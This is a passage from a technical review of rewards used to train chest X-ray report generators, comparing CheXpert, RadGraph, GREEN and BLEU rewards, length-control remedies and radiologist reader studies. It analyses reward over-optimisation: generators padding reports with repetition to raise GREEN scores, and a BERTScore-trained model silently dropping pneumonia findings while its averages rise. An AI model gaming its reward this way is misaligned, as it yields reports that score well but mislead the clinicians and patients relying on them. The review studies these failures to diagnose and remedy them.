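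Batch size is a plausible cause, but nobody has tested it. *REVA-PO* used a batch size of 8 for reinforcement learning, while Gundersen and colleagues used 512 X-rays. Averaging over 64 times as many X-rays makes the random error in the gradient about eight times smaller. This would help most with a reward that jumps whenever a label changes.

Training in the developers' set-up was also unstable with BLEU-4 as the reward. Sampled rewards fell towards zero early in training without the KL penalty, and training collapsed after about 6,000 steps if the model wasn't periodically reset to an earlier checkpoint. The collapse under CheXpert F1 is therefore good evidence that this reward fails in this set-up, but only weak evidence against label rewards in general.

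### How GREEN favours longer reports

Training with RadGraph F1 as the reward shortened RadVLM's reports, but training with GREEN can make reports longer. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GREEN to build preference pairs. Their generator writes four reports for each training X-ray, and a scoring program, the judge, compares each one with the reference report. The highest-scoring report becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The generator then trains on these pairs with DPO or a related method. They tried both GREEN and BERTScore as judges, with CheXagent and its successor CheXagent-2 as generators.

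The CheXagent reports with higher GREEN scores, used as the preferred examples in training, were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 56.3 words against 52.7. Training magnified this difference. With the DPO settings that gave the best GREEN score, average length rose from 56 words to 140, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58. Most of the extra text repeated earlier statements, verbatim or in meaning. Repetition can raise the score if GREEN's language model counts a repeated correct statement as another matched finding.

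The remedy was a length-controlled version of the score:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max\left(\dfrac{\text{words in generated report}}{\text{words in reference report}},\, 1\right)}.$$

LC-GREEN lowers a GREEN score of 0.75 to 0.375 when the report is twice as long as the reference. A report of the right length with a GREEN score of 0.5 keeps that score and now ranks higher. Reports shorter than the reference incur no penalty, so LC-GREEN would not prevent the kind of collapse seen in RadVLM.

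Hein and colleagues lacked the computing power to build new pairs with LC-GREEN and retrain on them, so they used it only to choose among the training settings they had already tried. This alone reduced the average report length from 140 words to 69 for DPO and from 100 to 58 for IPO, a related method. They also tested a variant of DPO with a length term in the loss. When the preferred report is longer, this term attributes part of the preference to length, so training pushes less strongly towards the longer report. For this variant, reports averaged 112 words with the setting chosen using GREEN and 54 with the setting chosen using LC-GREEN, where the length term is ten times as strong.

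The length control did not carry over fully to another hospital. On Stanford reports, the DPO version of CheXagent chosen using LC-GREEN scored 30% higher on GREEN than the model did before training, but only 10% higher on LC-GREEN, so much of the apparent improvement came with longer reports.

The next table compares the two judges, both used with DPO. CheXbert F1 is the mean of four variants (micro and macro, each with 14 and 5 labels) and is held out in every row.

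| Generator | Judge | GREEN | Mean CheXbert F1 | 14-label macro F1 | F1 for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | none | 0.249 | 47.9 | 38.9 | 0.227 |
| CheXagent | GREEN | 0.325 | 51.4 | 41.5 | 0.231 |
| CheXagent | BERTScore | 0.285 | 53.7 | 42.5 | 0.141 |
| CheXagent-2 | none | 0.326 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 0.284 |
| CheXagent-2 | GREEN | 0.387 | 56.4 | 45.8 | 0.325 |
| CheXagent-2 | BERTScore | 0.352 | 55.0 | 43.0 | 0.066 |

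Training CheXagent with BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity, led to a higher CheXbert F1 than training it with GREEN, a specialised medical judge. Hein and colleagues suggest that the generator over-optimised GREEN. But BERTScore lowered F1 for pneumonia in both generators, by more than three quarters in CheXagent-2. Radiologists infer pneumonia from an opacity and often hedge the diagnosis, so a report can omit it and still closely resemble the reference. The drop isn't visible in CheXagent-2's micro F1, which rose from 57.8 to 59.7 under BERTScore because the common findings improved.

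Each result comes from a single training run. For CheXagent-2, only the 14-label micro F1 differed significantly from its starting value, at the 10% level. The large drop for pneumonia is less likely to be due to chance than the small changes in the averages, but a repeated run would be a better test.

### Trading wording against labels

A reward can also combine wording and labels in any proportion. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization*, trained one generator to work with many proportions. Its reward for a report $Y$ is

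$$R(Y) = p_1\,\text{BLEU-1}(Y) + p_2\,F_1(Y), \qquad p_1 + p_2 = 1,$$

where BLEU-1 counts shared single words and F1 compares CheXbert labels. During training, the program draws the two weights at random and supplies them to the generator along with the image. After training, a user can set the weights and get reports that lean towards wording or towards labels. The results on MIMIC-CXR show the trade-off:

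| Weight on BLEU-1 | Weight on label F1 | BLEU-1 | Precision | Recall | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.416 | 0.363 | 0.315 | 0.316 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.413 | 0.375 | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.407 | 0.393 | 0.363 | 0.329 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.406 | 0.401 | 0.363 | 0.330 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.405 | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.335 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.392 | 0.436 | 0.376 | 0.353 |

Moving all the weight from wording to labels raises label F1 by 0.037 and lowers BLEU-1 by 0.024. About half of each change comes in the last step, when BLEU-1 loses its remaining weight. (The paper's text gives the rise in F1 as 0.363 to 0.436, but those are the precision values in its table.)

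The generator didn't collapse with all the reward weight on labels. This is weaker evidence than a separate run on label F1 would be, because all six rows come from one trained model. That model was also rewarded for BLEU-1 when it trained with other proportions, which may have kept the wording in the last row from degrading. Likewise, the first row does not measure what training on BLEU-1 alone can achieve.

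Xiao and colleagues describe the weights as radiologists' preferences, but no radiologist supplied them. Both scores in the trade-off are also training rewards, and the study has no clinical metric that was not used in training. It shows that the weights control the output, but not which weighting produces the most correct reports.

### Remedies, tested and assumed

Training with and without a remedy, while keeping everything else fixed, is the direct way to test it. The evidence for the common remedies varies a great deal:

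| Failure | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very short reports under RadGraph F1 | composite reward | Gundersen and colleagues tested RadCliQ, but not which of its parts helps |
| Ungrammatical text under entity or RadGraph rewards | BERTScore and SFT terms | assumed; Miura and colleagues and Delbrouck and colleagues trained no version without them |
| Unnatural wording under label F1 | a small BLEU-2 term | Lu and colleagues tested it |
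| Long, repetitive reports under GREEN | length control | Hein and colleagues tested it for choosing settings and in the DPO loss, but not in the judge |
| Unstable training | KL penalty, returns to the best checkpoint | *REVA-PO* tested both, but only with BLEU-4 as the reward |
| Normal reports for every X-ray | SFT before reinforcement learning | tested in *EditGRPO* |
| Noisy or tied label rewards | more sampled reports per X-ray | not tested with a label reward |
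| Loss of uncertain findings under RadGraph F1 | none proposed | – |

A comparison across studies gives some indirect support for the BERTScore and SFT terms. Delbrouck and colleagues' complete RadGraph reward raised CheXbert F1 by 6.6 points when used with these terms, but lowered RadVLM's by 14.9 without them. The generators, algorithms and versions of CheXbert F1 also differ, so the auxiliary terms are only one possible reason. RadCliQ also includes BERTScore, and BERTScore alone did nearly as well as RadCliQ on RadVLM. RadCliQ may therefore have prevented the short reports simply because it includes a measure of wording. A run on RadGraph F1 and BERTScore without RadCliQ's other components would help settle this.

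Gundersen and colleagues used a KL penalty in their GRPO runs, but RadVLM's reports still got shorter. Short, conventional sentences are probable under the starting model, so a model that writes only those may incur little penalty. A stronger penalty might have helped, but they did not vary its strength in this comparison.

*REVA-PO* varies the penalty coefficient between 0.05 and 0.12 on MIMIC-CXR. As the reference model becomes less certain about the next words, the penalty weakens for above-average reports and strengthens for below-average ones. The weaker penalty leaves more room for good reports that the model would rarely write. Varying the coefficient this way gave a CheXpert F1 of 0.506, compared with 0.484 for a fixed coefficient of 0.10 and 0.463 for no penalty.

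Returning to the best checkpoint also helped, since CheXpert F1 was 0.481 without it. Every third pass through the data, the current generator and the reference model for the KL penalty are both reset to the version with the best validation score. This sets the penalty to zero, so the generator can move further from the original SFT model after each reset. Protection against harmful drift then depends on the validation score. A generator that copied a radiologist's phrasing but left out a diagnosis could score well on a measure based mostly on wording, and the reset would make it the new starting point.

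## What radiologists found in the trained systems' reports

None of the five reader studies in the table below ran the most direct test of a clinical reward, which is to have radiologists read reports that one generator wrote after SFT alone and after reward training, without knowing which were which. Miura and colleagues and Delbrouck and colleagues each had radiologists choose between two different generators. *Pilot Retrospective Evaluation of an AI Chest X-ray Report Generator* (Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues) compared generated reports with radiologists' own. *DobicVLM* (Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues, 2026) compared its generator with the medical model it was built from. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* compared its generator, ARIVE, with two other generators and with the reference reports.

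| Study | Readers | X-ray studies | Reports compared | Readers' task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miura and colleagues | 2 radiologists | 100, random | BERTScore-trained generator; R2Gen | choose the one closer to the reference report |
| Delbrouck and colleagues | 2 radiologists | up to 100, covering all 14 labels | RadGraph-trained generator; Miura and colleagues' generator with the entailing reward | choose the better one, given the X-ray |
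| Nicolson and colleagues | 3 radiologists | 120, spread over eight findings | generated report; radiologist's report | choose the better one and give a reason |
| Adewuyi and colleagues | 2 radiologists, 2 other doctors | 69, common and rare findings | DobicVLM; MedGemma; Gemini 2.5 Flash | grade each on five criteria against the reference report |
| ARIVE | 1 radiologist | 100, random | ARIVE; PriorRG; Qwen3.5; reference report | grade how much editing each needs |

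The last three studies were blinded. Neither Miura and colleagues nor Delbrouck and colleagues mention blinding, although both refer to the competing reports only by number.

### Choosing between two generators

In Miura and colleagues' study, the radiologists preferred the BERTScore-trained generator in 36.5% of their judgements and R2Gen, an earlier generator trained only by SFT, in 12.0%. They saw no difference in the other 51.5%. When they had a preference, they chose the BERTScore-trained generator about 75% of the time. Miura and colleagues give no confidence interval. If the two radiologists had agreed on every report, there would be only about 48 independent preferences, and the 95% interval would be roughly 63% to 87%. Even then, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the result.

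Ties were common for two main reasons. Many of the X-rays were normal, and both generators described those about equally well. On X-rays with several abnormalities, each generator often got some wrong, which made it hard to choose the better report.

The result is weak evidence about clinical rewards, because the radiologists never read a report from a generator trained on an entity reward. Miura and colleagues chose the simplest of their reward-trained versions, reasoning that if it beat R2Gen, the others probably would too. That inference is doubtful, because the entity rewards made the generator miss more pneumothoraces. R2Gen also has a different architecture. Its CheXbert F1 was 34.6, about 20 points below that of the BERTScore-trained generator, and about half of this gap existed before any reinforcement learning.

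The published precision and recall suggest what the radiologists may have preferred. On the full test set, both generators made about 3,000 errors on the five main CheXbert labels, but of different kinds:

| | False findings | Missed findings |
|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | about 1,150 | about 1,900 |
| BERTScore-trained generator | about 2,120 | about 880 |

The radiologists favoured the generator that reported too much over the one that reported too little, if the 100 sampled reports were typical. But they were judging how closely each output matched a written report, and might have decided differently if each false finding had led to another scan.

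Delbrouck and colleagues' study came closer to testing correctness because the radiologists judged the reports against the X-ray. They scored each pair of reports from −2 to 2, considering whether the findings were correct and complete and whether a report contradicted itself. Only five of the 100 selected X-ray studies had the label "No Finding", and each abnormality appeared in at least ten. Pneumothorax appeared in 10% of the selected studies but only about 3% of the test reports. This selection made ties between two normal reports less likely, but it made the sample unlike a hospital's ordinary workload.

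On average, both radiologists preferred the generator trained on the partial RadGraph reward, although Delbrouck and colleagues note that its reports were not systematically better. Of the five studies, this one comes closest to comparing two clinical rewards, because the two groups trained on the same data and gave their clinical rewards the same weight. But the generators also differed in size and in how they processed the images. None of the three criteria dealt directly with hedging, which the RadGraph-trained generator had almost stopped doing.

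### Generated reports against radiologists' own

In Nicolson and colleagues' study at Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane, three consultant radiologists each compared generated reports with radiologists' reports for the same 120 X-ray studies, giving 360 judgements. They judged the generated report to be at least as good in 43% of these comparisons, which the group calls "acceptable".

The conference abstract with this result doesn't name the generator. It was probably CXRMate-2 or a closely related system, because the abstract's ten authors also wrote the paper on CXRMate-2, a successor to the CXRMate system that Nicolson led in 2023. PulseAugur's *CXRMate-2 model generates clinically acceptable chest X-ray reports*, an AI-written news summary of that paper, gives a similar figure, 45%. According to the summary, the group used reinforcement learning to bring the generated reports closer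 in meaning to radiologists' reports.

"Acceptable" here means no worse than the radiologist's report. A generated report that was safe to use but slightly worse would therefore not count, and a poor one would count if the radiologist's was equally poor. The benchmark for matching radiologists is above 50%, because ties count as acceptable. If readers had no preference in a fifth of cases and otherwise chose each side equally often, 60% of the generated reports would be acceptable.

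Readers more often preferred the radiologists' reports for both recall and precision, meaning that the generated reports omitted more findings and included more wrong ones. They more often preferred the generated reports for readability, which CheXbert and RadGraph scores don't measure. Acceptability was 46% for simple pleural effusion and 33% for pulmonary congestion, a build-up of fluid in the lung vessels.

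These differences between findings are very uncertain. If the 120 studies were spread evenly, each finding had only 15, and a percentage based on 15 studies has a margin of error of up to about 25 points. According to PulseAugur's summary, there was no significant preference between generated and radiologists' reports for most findings, but with so few studies even a large difference could go undetected.

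The readers also disagreed with one another. All three gave the same answer for only 36% of the studies, with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.128. A generator trained to satisfy one of these radiologists would often fail to satisfy the other two.

ARIVE's developers asked a different question. Their radiologist graded reports by how much editing they needed, and the table shows the share that needed at most minor edits:

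| Report | At most minor edits | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reference report | 81% | 3.88 |
| Qwen3.5 | 56% | 3.51 |
| ARIVE | 50% | 3.47 |
| PriorRG | 40% | 3.31 |

With 100 cases, the margin of error for the difference between two generators is about 14 points, which is too wide to rank ARIVE against the other two. The gap between the generators and the reference reports is clear, but this radiologist thought 19% of the reference reports, which other radiologists had written, needed more than minor edits.

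Percentages from different reader studies are not comparable, because they depend so much on the question readers were asked. In *DobicVLM*, readers accepted the impression in 27.2% of the generator's reports. In *CPVB-RG* (2026), radiologists judged 89.6% of 135 generated reports "overall correct", a category that includes reports with minor omissions. One radiologist assessed each report and two others reviewed it, so the three opinions may not have been independent. The study gives no comparable figure for rival reports or an earlier version of the generator, so the 89.6% doesn't measure the effect of any training method.

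### A reward that left out follow-up advice

Adewuyi and colleagues built DobicVLM from MedGemma-4B, an open medical vision-language model, using about 1,000 private pairs of X-rays and reports. They applied SFT and then GRPO, with six sampled reports per X-ray. The reward for a report $Y$ uses neither CheXbert nor RadGraph. It is a weighted sum of four simple checks:

$$R(Y) = 0.30\,\text{headings} + 0.30\,\text{anatomy} + 0.35\,\text{wording} + 0.05\,\text{length}.$$

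The first term checks for four section headings. The anatomy term is the share of a fixed list of anatomical terms that the report mentions, and the wording term is the ROUGE-L overlap between the generated and reference impressions. A report with the right headings, every term on the list and a suitable length scores 0.65 out of 1 even if everything in it is false.

The four doctors read 69 cases that the group had kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of reports they accepted on each criterion:

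| Criterion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MedGemma | DobicVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate impression | 10.7 | 26.3 | 27.2 |
| Medical terminology | 82.3 | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| Few invented findings | 41.0 | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| Completeness | 70.0 | 62.7 | 60.2 |
| Appropriate referral | 36.1 | 48.3 | 30.9 |

Adewuyi and colleagues emphasise that DobicVLM's impressions were accurate about 2.5 times as often as those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's general-purpose model. The comparison with MedGemma is more relevant to the training, and DobicVLM scored 0.9 points higher. The paper mentions 276 evaluations in total. Even if each generator received 276, a difference of 0.9 points would be two or three ratings, far too few to distinguish from chance.

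The only change from MedGemma that is probably real is the fall in appropriate referrals (recommendations for follow-up or further imaging). The fall is 17 points, slightly more than the margin of error even if each case counts only once. The reward gives no credit for recommendations, and none of the four required headings is for them. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest a similar cause, that the wording term concentrates on the impression while the length limit leaves little room for anything else.

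The DobicVLM developers' explanation for the low completeness is less convincing. They write that they deliberately put accuracy ahead of exhaustive reporting, but 30% of the reward is for mentioning as many anatomical structures as possible. The doctors still found DobicVLM's reports no more complete than MedGemma's. A report gets credit for mentioning "lung fields" whether or not it describes what is wrong with them.

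The study can't separate the effect of GRPO from that of SFT, because the doctors read no reports from the SFT version. During SFT, Adewuyi and colleagues flipped some training images at random. If they flipped them left to right without changing the reports, those images taught the generator to name the wrong side. They publish no automatic scores, so it is unclear whether the reward rose while the doctors' grades barely changed.

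### Where readers and scores disagree

In the two early studies, the radiologists preferred the generator with the higher CheXbert F1. In ARIVE's reader study, the radiologist graded ARIVE and Qwen3.5 about equally, although a score based on agreement with the reference reports would favour ARIVE. ARIVE's developers used a language model to extract the observations from the reports the radiologist had graded. Qwen3.5's reports contained 216 observations that the reference reports did not support, compared with 66 for ARIVE, and captured only slightly more of the reference findings.

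One possible reason is that some of the 216 observations were visible in the X-rays but missing from the reference reports, as Kobayashi and colleagues found with many enlarged hearts. The radiologist may also have regarded false findings as easy to delete. The reference-based reward penalises these extra findings, which is a mistake if they were real. If they were false, the penalty is right and the radiologist was lenient. Checking the 216 observations against the images would show how many were real.

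A single report can also become more correct while its score falls. *REVA-PO*, which used BLEU-4 as the reward, acknowledges a radiologist's help with a radiological evaluation, but its main text gives no reader results. It compares reports on two X-rays before and after reinforcement learning. For one of them, the radiologist's report describes a consolidation in the right lower lung that may be pneumonia. After SFT, the generator placed the consolidation on the left. After reinforcement learning, it described an "airspace opacity" in the right lower lung, "concerning for pneumonia".

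The second report is clearly better, but its label score is probably worse. The paper lists the reference labels as consolidation, pneumonia and support devices. The SFT report matches two of these and adds no others, for an F1 of 0.80. If the labeller treats "concerning for pneumonia" as positive, as it seems to have done for the reference, the second report also matches two, pneumonia and support devices. But it has "lung opacity" in place of "consolidation", which lowers its F1 to 0.67. A label reward would then have favoured the SFT report, even though that report names the wrong lung.

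In the other example, the SFT report exaggerated a mildly enlarged heart and added three findings that the developers call hallucinations, including atelectasis and a tortuous aorta. All three were absent after reinforcement learning. These two examples are the only readings here of a generator's reports from immediately before and after reward training, but the developers chose both cases, and the reward, BLEU-4, is not a clinical one.

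### The missing comparison and clinical use

A before-and-after study would need more X-rays than any of these to reliably detect a modest improvement. Suppose radiologists see no difference in half the pairs, as in Miura and colleagues' study, and prefer the reward-trained version in 60% of the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting this preference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 195 decided pairs, or 390 X-rays with one reader each. If the preference were 75%, about 60 X-rays would be enough, so studies of 69 to 120 X-rays can detect an improvement that large.

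None of these studies provides evidence from clinical use. The readers all worked with past X-rays that a radiologist had already reported, and no patient's care depended on a generated report. Grading a finished report also differs from correcting a draft under time pressure, when a radiologist may accept a false finding they would not have written themselves. A prospective study could measure how long corrections take and how many false or missing findings remain in the signed report. Adewuyi and colleagues recommend DobicVLM only for teaching and for drafts that a doctor always reviews. Nicolson and colleagues plan to use their pilot results to refine their generator and to calculate the sample size for a larger evaluation.
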